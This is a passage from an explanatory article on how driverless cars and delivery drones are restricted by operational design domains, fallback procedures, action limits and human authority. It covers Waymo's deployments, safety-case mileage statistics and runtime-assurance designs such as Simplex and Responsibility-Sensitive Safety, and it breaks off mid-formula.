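# Limited autonomy in driverless cars and drones: why their decisions are restricted, and where restriction fails

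## What it means to limit a driverless car or drone

In a driverless car, hardware and software together called an automated driving system (ADS) do all of the driving, with no human supervising the road. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot aboard. A person may fly it by remote control, or it may follow a route by itself while someone on the ground monitors it. Both now serve paying customers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Delivery drones carry groceries, meals and medical supplies.

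For almost every driverless car or drone, operators and regulators decide in advance where it may operate, what it may do there, and which decisions stay with a person. They also set a procedure for when those conditions no longer hold. People often call this "narrow" autonomy, but the term is imprecise, because a car confined to one city still has to handle whatever happens there.

### The driving loop

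The software in a typical driverless car repeats a loop of four stages many times a second. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as cyclist or parked van. Prediction estimates a few possible paths for each moving object. A cyclist approaching a parked van, for example, will probably ride straight on but may swing out around it. Planning generates possible paths for the car and picks one. Control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A drone's autopilot runs much the same loop, but its control stage sets rotor speeds. Some newer cars merge the stages into an end-to-end system, in which one trained model maps sensor data to a driving path or controls.

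The planning stage shows why "narrow" misleads. Suppose a planner considers seven steering settings and five levels of braking or acceleration, and looks ten steps ahead. Each step offers 35 combinations, so ten steps offer 35^10 sequences, or about 2.8 quadrillion. Real planners discard nearly all of these unexamined and score the remainder with something like this:

cost = a × collision risk + b × rule-breaking + c × discomfort − d × progress

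The letters a to d are weights, which engineers set by hand or a model learns from data, and the vehicle takes the path with the lowest cost. A robotaxi therefore has a lot of freedom in how it drives down a street, but its makers limit its task, where it can operate and the goals it may pursue.

The field's standard vocabulary makes the same distinction. It comes from J3016, which the engineering association SAE International issued in its current form in April 2021. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* carries the equivalent ISO text. The "dynamic driving task" in J3016 includes steering, speed control, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes strategic decisions such as scheduling trips and selecting destinations, so an automated driving system (ADS) can perform the whole driving task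 without choosing where to go.

### Who responds when the system cannot

J3016 is best known for its six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Each level describes a feature rather than a whole vehicle, so one car can offer a Level 2 feature on the motorway and a Level 4 feature in a car park. The levels matter here mainly because they define who has to act when the system cannot go on.

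At Levels 1 and 2, the driver must supervise all the time. European rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, allow only an automated driving system (ADS) to let the driver disengage from driving. At Level 3, the ADS drives, but a person must stay ready to take over. J3016 gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that comes to a crash scene. The feature issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then steers around the wreckage. At Level 4, which includes today's robotaxis, the system must handle such situations without help from passengers. Level 5 requires the same with no restriction on conditions.

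Those conditions make up the operational design domain, or ODD: the roads, area, speeds, weather and times of day for which engineers designed the system. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines the ODD mathematically. A set of attributes, each with its possible values, describes the vehicle's surroundings. The operational domain is every combination of those values, and the ODD is the subset in which the system should operate safely. In Shakeri's example, a system may run only on motorways, with no pedestrians present, at up to 60 km/h. Three road types, with pedestrians either present or absent, make six combinations, and the ODD includes only one of them, at speeds up to the limit. A car leaves the ODD as soon as any one condition is no longer met, for example when a person climbs over the barrier onto the motorway.

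The next step is the fallback, which at Level 4 in J3016 aims for a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In one J3016 example, a vehicle confined to a geofence, or virtual boundary, around a city centre has a system failure. It switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. Stopping in the current lane also meets the definition. J3016 allows an ADS to drive outside its ODD for a time during the fallback. For example, a car that meets sudden snow has to drive through some of it to reach the kerb.

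Because so many endings are acceptable, the term "minimal risk condition" is ambiguous. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the "attainable" condition, which is the best state a given ADS can reach, from the "expected" one, which depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle but not on the ADS's shortcomings. A system that can brake during a fallback but cannot change lanes attains its minimal risk condition by stopping in the fast lane, though anyone who expected it to use the empty shoulder would call that a failure. The UN rules of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance to those rules, which would still allow a range of endings. The car could end up in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot, as long as it has stopped fully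 and applied the parking brake.

A manufacturer presents all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that under the draft UN rules, the argument has to cover the hazards, what the manufacturer did about them, and whether testing was sufficient for the system's intended scope, which the ODD sets. To be safe enough, automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reported.

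### Domain, action and authority

"Narrow" can refer to any of three restrictions, and arguments about autonomy often slide from one to another.

A domain limit restricts where and when a system may operate, but the permitted domain can be wide. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) for California covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking lots, at every speed limit and at all hours, in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation on roads with widespread snow or ice, and anywhere outside a mapped area. The snow and ice exclusion has little effect in Los Angeles. A similar one would restrict service noticeably in Denver, where Waymo has also opened and where about 56 inches of snow fall in a year, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

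The permit sets only the outer boundary, and the operator can choose a smaller territory on any given day. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway trips while it worked on its software (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*) and suspended all service in several cities because of flooding (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). In October, it announced nearly 250 more square miles of service across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

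An action limit restricts which manoeuvres a system may carry out, whatever its planner proposes. Waymo designs its cars to avoid stopping on rail tracks, even in slow, heavy traffic, according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) mentions that its cars did not traditionally drive across private driveways, although driveways appear in the company's California domain. Engineers can build an action limit by deleting forbidden paths before the planner scores them. They can also add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the system during operation and can override it. Raising the weight on rule-breaking in the cost formula is a weaker measure, because a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh the penalty.

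An authority limit restricts which decisions a system may make without a person. A familiar example is an armed drone that can find and track a target but cannot fire until a human approves. In civil systems, the decisions left to people can include whether to cancel the day's flights or let a police officer drive a stranded robotaxi by hand.

The three categories partly overlap. Shakeri lists a 60 km/h cap among the domain conditions, although it restricts the car's own behaviour. A geofence is a domain limit, but software enforces it by rejecting any path that crosses the boundary. The distinction is still useful because the three kinds of limit fail in different ways. A domain limit protects nobody if the machine fails to detect that its conditions have ended. An action limit, such as a ban on crossing a solid line, may rule out the only swerve that would have avoided a crash. An authority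 limit can fail because the person responsible is slow, badly informed or busy with another vehicle.

### One robotaxi trip

People make many of the decisions about a Waymo ride in California before the car moves. The state has approved the territory, and Waymo has tested the system there and built detailed 3D maps that include rail crossings and transit lanes. The operator verifies that the car is ready and engages the automated driving system (ADS), a step that J3016 calls dispatch. The rider then picks a destination within the service area.

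The car's first real decision is where to stop for the rider. According to Waymo, the software uses live sensor data and the map to weigh parking law, open kerb space, other road users, the rider's convenience and the likely effect on congestion. On the road, the car chooses its lane, speed, distance from the car ahead and when to yield. It tends to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier. Some routing decisions apply to the whole fleet. When one car encounters an unplanned road closure, Waymo can quickly reroute the rest.

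When a driverless car reaches a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones, its software can send a remote assistant a question, such as which lane the cones are meant to close. The assistant sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the sensors have detected, and can rewind the recording. The assistant may then mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, propose a path. According to Waymo, the automated driving system evaluates this input, stays in control throughout, and may stop anyway if stopping looks safest.

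Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 such agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for roughly 43 cars, far too few for continuous supervision. The agents answer requests and do not watch particular cars.

Waymo told the California regulator that, as an exception to the advice-only rule, specially trained agents can move a car remotely in very limited circumstances, such as getting a stuck car out of a freeway lane and onto the shoulder, at very low speed and over a very short distance. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that a Waymo could be classed as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it seeks help. Waymo's account of who steers seems more accurate for ordinary requests. But an agent's answer about which lane is open can determine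 what the car does next, so authority is less clearly divided between agent and car than the word "advice" suggests.

If a component fails or snow starts to settle, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, so it looks for a place to pull over, using the same method as for an ordinary drop-off. People then do most of the work. Support staff talk to the riders and can hail them another car, a roadside crew or tow truck collects the stranded car, and an agent can authorise the police to switch that car to manual driving.

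On most trips, the car selects a drop-off point. A rider who dislikes it can ask the car to pull ahead. The screen then shows the next eligible spot, and the rider can accept it or cancel.

### One delivery flight

In a drone delivery, more of the decisions are made before departure. A typical service flies drones beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS), and only where aviation rules and the operator's permissions allow it. When a customer places an order, software checks that the address is in the served area, the parcel is within the weight limit, and the forecast wind and rain are within set limits. It then plans the whole route, including heights, to stay inside a geofence and clear of the operator's other flights. Depending on the service, a person or an automatic check approves the takeoff.

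A drone's autopilot has less to decide than a robotaxi does. It holds the route, corrects for wind, compares the remaining battery charge with the distance home and, on drones with the right equipment, moves out of the way of other aircraft. A remote pilot, often responsible for several drones at once, watches for alerts and can order a drone to hold, return or land, but does not normally steer.

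A delivery drone's task is most open-ended at the customer's address. Many drones hover there and lower the parcel on a line instead of landing. The software has to assess from camera images whether the drop area is clear of people, pets and washing lines. If it is not, the drone usually carries the parcel back, because the operator has fixed in advance how far it may depart from the planned spot.

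Fallback is harder for a drone than for a car, because a car can wait on the shoulder for hours while a drone that stops in mid-air keeps using its battery. Operators therefore load a ranked list of contingencies before take-off, such as returning to base, diverting to another landing site, or landing immediately in the safest place available. The drone selects from that list according to the fault and the remaining charge, and a person goes out to collect the drone.

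### Where opinion divides

People who want to limit the domain argue that a machine can run without supervision when its surroundings are closed enough. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* cites driverless subway trains as an example, and notes that driving on open roads generally still needs human monitoring. Those who want to limit the actions argue that fixed rules should bound whatever a planner proposes, because nobody can fully predict the output of a complicated or learned planner. Others want to keep people in authority because they believe some decisions, above all the use of force, need someone who can answer for them. Advocates of general skill reply that a system trained on enough varied experience will handle surprises better than any list of conditions or prohibitions, and that limits are at best a temporary measure.

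Companies combine these positions. Waymo, for example, describes its technology as highly transferable to new environments, but validates it again before letting a car drive with no one inside in a new area.

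## The case for limiting where and when a car drives itself

The main engineering argument for a domain limit is that a safety claim can only be checked if it specifies an environment. An engineer checking the claim that a car drives safely on dry motorways in daylight, at up to 60 km/h, knows which roads to test on, what data to collect and which hazards to leave out. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* recommends using the operational design domain (ODD) to define test environments and to assess whether a dataset covers the right conditions. Developers who cannot show that a car is safe enough in the conditions they first chose may have to narrow those conditions.

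Developers can therefore adjust the domain as part of the safety case. Shrinking it narrows the safety claim, possibly to one that the available evidence is enough to support. A developer who accepts no domain limit can only improve the car or gather more evidence. Waymo applied the same principle in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), basing its decisions to deploy on an analysis of the risks specific to a particular ODD.

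### Writing the domain down

Two standards, PAS 1883 from the British standards body BSI and the international ISO 34503, provide the terms for describing driving conditions. Both sort conditions into three categories, which Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* lists as scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery includes the type of road, its lanes and junctions, tunnels, bridges and roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light, dust or smoke, and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the car's own motion.

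For each item on the list, a developer states which values the system accepts. The results vary widely. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, contrasts a low-speed shuttle, which might run on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system, which might need a divided four-lane road and dry weather. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, the subject of *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. Waymo's California domain is much broader and has no entry for moving objects, so it doesn't rule out any kind of traffic.

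The wording of an operational design domain (ODD) matters because someone has to decide whether a given road on a given morning falls inside it. Waymo's exclusion of "widespread" snow or ice, for example, specifies no depth or share of the road surface. A person can judge whether snow is widespread, but a runtime monitor needs a numerical threshold. ASAM is developing a machine-readable language for such statements, though *Formalizing Operational Design Domains* (2025) still found little guidance on connecting an ODD to tests or to real-time monitoring. Shakeri adds that the standards classify features of the world, whereas an ODD is specific to one vehicle system and changes whenever engineers change its sensors or design.

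### How much a limit removes

Suppose a developer describes driving conditions with ten attributes, such as road type, light and rainfall, and each attribute has four possible values. That makes 1,048,576 (4^10) combinations. If the developer limits the car to two values of each attribute, 1,024 (2^10) combinations remain. Each restriction removes only half of one attribute's values, but together they remove 99.9% of the combinations.

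Counting combinations overstates the gain, because many of the million never occur, such as settled snow on a hot afternoon, and many others are very rare. Suppose the two accepted values of each of the ten attributes cover 95% of driving. If the attributes were independent, 0.95^10, or about 60%, of driving would still fall inside the domain. The developer would have removed nearly all the combinations but only about 40% of the driving. In practice, conditions such as snow, cold and poor light tend to occur together, which would usually raise the 60%.

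The quantity that matters is risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates it by adding up a product over every scenario in the ODD:

risk = sum of (exposure × crash probability × severity)

How much risk an exclusion removes depends on how often the excluded scenario comes up (its exposure) and how badly the car handles it. A combination of conditions that never occurs adds no risk, so excluding it doesn't make the car safer. Excluding snow might reduce risk a lot, even in a city with few snowy days, if the car is bad enough at driving on it. The number of combinations an exclusion rules out is therefore a poor guide to whether it is worth having.

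The number of combinations also exaggerates the testing burden. Testers rarely try every combination, and a few dozen tests can include every pair of values for ten such attributes. But many different events can happen within each combination. For example, a dry street at noon counts as one combination, however a cyclist behaves there.

The counting argument supports BMW's traffic-jam system much better than Waymo's robotaxis, because Waymo's California domain still includes most values of most attributes. Waymo's most effective restrictions are probably keeping its cars within a mapped area and testing before they enter a new one.

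### The mileage problem

A simpler way to establish safety would be to drive the cars a long way and count the deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far they would have to drive.

Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance of getting through a mile without one is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles in a row is (1 − F)^n. A developer who wants to claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F must drive far enough that a car with rate F would have had only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

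(1 − F)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F). When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109). If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

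Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They called driving such distances before release an impossible proposition, which was reasonable when Google's whole fleet was 55 cars. A fleet of 3,000, about the size of Waymo's, would need five months at that pace, though it would take longer in practice because robotaxis stop to charge and wait for riders. But the easiest of their tests is the one that requires 275 million miles. Measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 11 billion miles, or 17 years for the same 3,000 cars. Developers also change their software many times over such a period, but the formula assumes a constant failure rate.

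A car that never leaves one suburb needs as many test miles as a car that goes everywhere, if both have to meet the same death rate, because the formula does not include the size of the domain. A smaller domain does change which miles count. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016), a reply to the RAND figures on a mailing list for safety engineers, adds that the test cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers in the comparison. Suppose snow makes up 1% of driving and a regulator wants separate proof for snow. A car driving in the ordinary mix of weather would have to cover 27.5 billion miles to log 275 million on snow, but a developer who excludes snow from the domain would not need that proof.

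Kalra and Paddock used the national death rate as their human benchmark because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere, and they noted that a system limited to certain conditions needs a different one. The lower the human death rate in those conditions, the more miles the system must drive to show that it does no worse. If people die in slow motorway jams at a tenth of the average rate, a traffic-jam system needs 2.75 billion miles. The system with the narrowest limits can therefore need the most test miles, even though it may pose very little danger.

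But mileage is never the only evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to the same mailing list, treats test miles as adding to the confidence a developer already had. Suppose, for example, that a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate, and the car then drives 50 million miles without a death. Someone who was 90% sure of the lower rate beforehand can now be about 96% sure, while someone who was 50% sure reaches only about 74%. A domain limit helps mainly by raising that initial confidence, because engineers can analyse a small set of conditions more thoroughly than a large one.

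### Faults, and failures without a fault

Two international standards cover different parts of a vehicle's safety analysis. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that stops sending images or a chip that corrupts a braking command. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that occurs when every part works as built but the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, low sun shining into a working camera may cause the perception software to miss a pedestrian. ISO 21448 calls circumstances such as the low sun "triggering conditions".

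ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Ordinary driving that the car handles well in tests | Low sun at a crossing, after testers have found the problem |
| **Unknown** | Harmless situations that nobody has listed | Dangerous situations that nobody has thought of |

Developers reduce the group of known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the car or restricting its use. They reduce the unknown group by searching for hazards in simulation, on test tracks and on the road, so that they can address the ones they find. Under the approach in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), the safety argument has to give sufficient confidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios will stay within acceptable limits.

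It is hard to make a safety argument about scenarios nobody has identified. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes one of Waymo's methods, which is to track how quickly new scenarios with a high potential for injury turn up. If new ones have almost stopped appearing, few common ones probably remain to be found. The Good–Turing formula, a standard statistical estimate, puts the chance that the next encounter is of a new type at roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. With 10,000 encounters and 20 such types, the chance is about 0.2%. The estimate holds only while the mix of conditions stays the same.

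A domain limit can remove hazards that nobody has identified, which no search for hazards can do. A developer who keeps cars off snowy roads avoids every hazard peculiar to snow, including those no engineer has imagined. This is probably the best technical argument for limiting the domain. A domain limit does not help when a mattress falls off a lorry on a dry motorway at noon, because that hazard does not depend on any excluded condition.

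The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 lists the situations a vehicle may be in and rates each hazard by its severity, exposure, and how well people can control the outcome. Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of a Swedish research project whose partners included Volvo Cars, argues that this method does not directly suit an automated driving system (ADS), because the list of situations may be too long to complete and the system's own decisions change the exposure, for instance when it slows down before a blind corner.

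The project proposed a risk budget instead. Developers first set a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from minor damage to death. They then divide incidents into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, defined so that together they cover every possible incident, and work out how much of each budget each type may use. Developers deal with the variety of situations in the design, where they can reduce it by making the car cautious and choosing its ODD well. The weak point is the step from incidents to consequences, because developers need good data on what share of each type of collision is fatal. Warg accepts that this has to be well substantiated.

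The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists the topics the safety case has to address, including the operational design domain (ODD) and what happens when the vehicle leaves it, and calls for independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum mileage. Analyses under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can serve as evidence in the safety case.

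### Keeping the car inside its domain

All of this evidence assumes that the car stays within the conditions the developer tested. If it drives onto snow, results from dry roads no longer support the claim that it is safe. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) sets out four strategies for keeping the car within those conditions. The table gives an example and a likely weakness of each.

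| Strategy | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build the limit into the feature | The software cannot command more than 60 km/h | It works only for the car's own behaviour |
| Check before accepting the trip | The car refuses to start if the forecast includes snow | Conditions can change on the way |
| Define the condition in advance | The route planner uses only roads on an approved map | The map can go out of date |
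| Measure the condition while driving | Sensors look for snow on the road surface | The sensors can miss it |

A limit built into the feature is the most dependable, because the car doesn't have to check for it on the road. Developers can't build in a limit on the weather, so they have to combine the other strategies. When Waymo suspended service in several cities because of flooding, it was in effect applying the pre-trip check to whole cities at once. The car then has to measure conditions during the drive to catch whatever the earlier checks missed, and whether cars can do this reliably is a separate, harder question.

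The car also has to anticipate leaving its ODD. In one of ESPLANADE's examples, a lorry's driving system constantly checks that it is inside its ODD and will stay there. When it detects that it is about to leave, it starts to hand control back to the user, and if the user doesn't respond, it brakes to a stop in its lane. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, treat stopping as a way of staying inside the ODD. They also argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because a car with a damaged sensor or weak brakes may be unable to reach the best one.

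Crossing from one set of conditions to another can be dangerous even if the system supports both. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* considers a car following another on a highway, at a distance that is safe in clear weather. When it starts to rain, the same gap is suddenly too short. The effect is large when grip falls sharply. From 100 km/h, a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 55 metres, while one that can brake at only 2 on snow needs about 193.

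Fraunhofer's researchers check whether the car could still avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead braked hard, and how long it would take to restore a safe gap. They derive a threshold for each, and the results determine whether the car can continue or must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. A cautious developer would also set the limit at conditions somewhat easier than the hardest the car can handle, so that the car has time to react.

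### Widening the domain in stages

Domain limits need not be permanent. A developer can start where its evidence of safety is strongest, collect more, and then extend the limits. Waymo (2018) announced its first driverless testing in California, in parts of five towns around its headquarters. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later allowed commercial service in parts of two counties. In November 2025 it approved a much larger area, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported.

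| Permission | Area | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing, 2018 | Parts of Mountain View, Sunnyvale, Palo Alto and two neighbouring towns | Roads up to 65 mph, day and night, fog and light rain |
| Early commercial permit | Parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties | Roads up to 65 mph, rain and light fog |
| From November 2025 | The whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California | All speed limits, all rain and fog, no widespread snow or ice |

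According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares its system's driving in a new city with a proven baseline and looks for local peculiarities. If necessary, it refines the software to deal with them, then validates the result on the road and in simulation. The company applies the same readiness review to a new area, a new vehicle model and any software update that affects safety, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

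That review has twelve criteria. For one of them, according to Favarò and colleagues, engineers put the system through conflicts that other road users cause and compare its ability to avoid a crash with a behavioural benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the road. Another compares predicted collisions per million miles with an adjusted human rate. A third covers improper stops and strandings, including cars that halt near high-speed routes. The reviewers judge the results for a stated vehicle, ODD, set of locations and size of deployment. Size matters because a fault that strands one car a month in a fleet of 50 would strand one every day or two in a fleet of 1,000.

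Waymo did not publish its pass marks for these criteria. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use. Waymo's own safety committees run the approval process. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the process has the right parts, but not how strict Waymo is.

Waymo's launch in San Diego went through these stages. In November 2025, the motor vehicle department approved a territory that includes the city. In July 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that cars there would soon run with no specialist at the wheel, at first for employees only. On 14 August, the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's other regulator of robotaxis, approved an updated passenger safety plan for the wider domain in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). At the start of September, Waymo began gradually admitting the public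 from a list of tens of thousands who had signed up, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026). Six weeks later, Waymo opened the service to anyone with the app, according to *From the road* (2026). By the end of October, the company was extending it north to La Jolla, as Lambert reported.

Waymo also introduces new vehicles and prepares for new weather in stages. In July, its new Hyundai IONIQ 5 cars were driving themselves with a specialist still aboard. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo made training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York to prepare for Denver's winter.

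Waymo reports that it finds fewer local peculiarities with each city it enters. If that continues, each new city will need less work, and the geographic limit will matter less. But experience in existing cities cannot show how often a new one will produce something unfamiliar, so some new testing is hard to avoid. The developer must also decide how much of its earlier work to repeat. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* project aims to link each piece of safety analysis to the environmental assumptions behind it, so that the developer can see which pieces to redo when the domain changes. A company entering its first city with trams would then need to revisit only the analyses that assumed there were none.

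## The case for fixed rules around the driving software

A car that never leaves dry motorways can still come across a mattress in its lane, and its planner can choose a bad response. An action limit can stop the car from carrying it out. In the strongest version, the planner may propose any action, but a small runtime monitor decides what the car does.

Fixed rules are attractive mainly because checking a path is easier than planning one. A planner has to compare many paths for comfort and progress as well as safety, while a checker only has to work out whether the car could still avoid a crash after following one path. Engineers can write that test as a few equations and sometimes prove that it works, which is rarely possible for a large neural network.

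### The Simplex pattern

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes Sha's "Simplex" architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They can run the fast program, allowing it only to rearrange the items, and then check in a single pass through the list that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

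Driving is harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is "correct". Sha's solution is to check where the command would leave the vehicle:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command. In a driverless car, this is the planner.
2. A monitor predicts the state the vehicle would be in after carrying out the command.
3. If a simple trusted controller could still keep the vehicle safe from that state, the command goes through, even if it looks odd.
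4. If not, the monitor blocks the command and the trusted controller takes over.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. Boeing developed the normal one for that aircraft. The secondary one uses control laws from the older 747, which are simpler and have been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

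Engineers often call the general approach runtime assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that the safety proof doesn't get harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they change that controller. Test mileage, by contrast, loses some of its value with every software change. But Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a source of extra confidence, and still want some independent reason to trust the advanced controller.

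The advanced controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Why the switch has to come early

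A monitor that waits for a safety rule to be broken is useless if it is then too late for the trusted controller to act. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule against hitting walls, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore needs to distinguish states that only satisfy the rules now from recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely.

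The monitor also has to allow for its own delay. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common method is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the vehicle's state can change and how often the monitor checks it. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, looks two check intervals ahead, so that the trusted controller runs at least once before the vehicle leaves the safe region.

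A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle needs 40 metres to stop if its trusted controller brakes at 5 m/s². If the monitor checks ten times a second, two intervals last 0.2 seconds. In that time, a faulty planner accelerating at 3 m/s² would take the car another 4 metres and raise its stopping distance to over 42 metres. The monitor therefore has to step in about 46.5 metres from the obstacle.

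Because the monitor switches early, it sometimes overrides a planner that was about to brake anyway. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes reducing these interventions by using several trusted controllers, each able to recover from different states. The monitor selects the one that would recover fastest.

Engineers also need a rule for handing control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a rule that returns control to the advanced controller only once the vehicle is safe and stable, and that takes into account how long the trusted controller has been active. Without such a rule, control could switch back and forth every fraction of a second.

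*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the pattern's original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. An operating-system crash that takes down the monitor or the trusted controller therefore removes the protection. One remedy Sha describes is to build the trusted part directly into a separate chip, where such a crash can't affect it.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

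Recovery is a fairly well-defined problem for an aircraft avoiding the ground, because the ground stays where it is. Whether a car can recover depends on what other drivers do next, and a monitor that allowed for everything they could physically do would never let the car move. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy highway, surrounded by other vehicles. The car cannot guarantee that it won't be hit, whatever it does.

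Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, looked for an answer in the legal duty of care. Human drivers make reasonable assumptions about each other, and the law blames those who fail to take reasonable care. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns this into mathematics. It starts from five common-sense rules:

1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
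3. Don't insist on right of way when someone else fails to give it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid any crash you can, as long as you don't cause another one.

To apply these rules, RSS defines a safe distance between two cars along the lane and another across it. A situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. Two cars side by side are always too close along the lane, but they are in no danger until one drifts towards the other. One car following another is always too close across the lane, so the danger starts when the gap between them becomes too short.

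The "proper response" depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the sideways distance, the cars have to stop moving towards each other. If it was the following distance, the rear car may drive freely within an acceleration limit for a short response time, then has to brake at or above a set minimum rate until the gap is safe again. If the other driver doesn't respond properly, the fifth rule applies, and the car has to take evasive action if it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else.

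RSS can therefore supply the missing parts of a Simplex design for road traffic. The monitor calculates the safe distances, using the response time as its margin, and the trusted controller carries out the proper response.

### The following distance

The minimum safe gap behind another car is the positive part of this expression (if the result is negative, the gap is zero):

v_r × t + a × t²/2 + (v_r + a × t)²/(2 × b_min) − v_f²/(2 × b_max)

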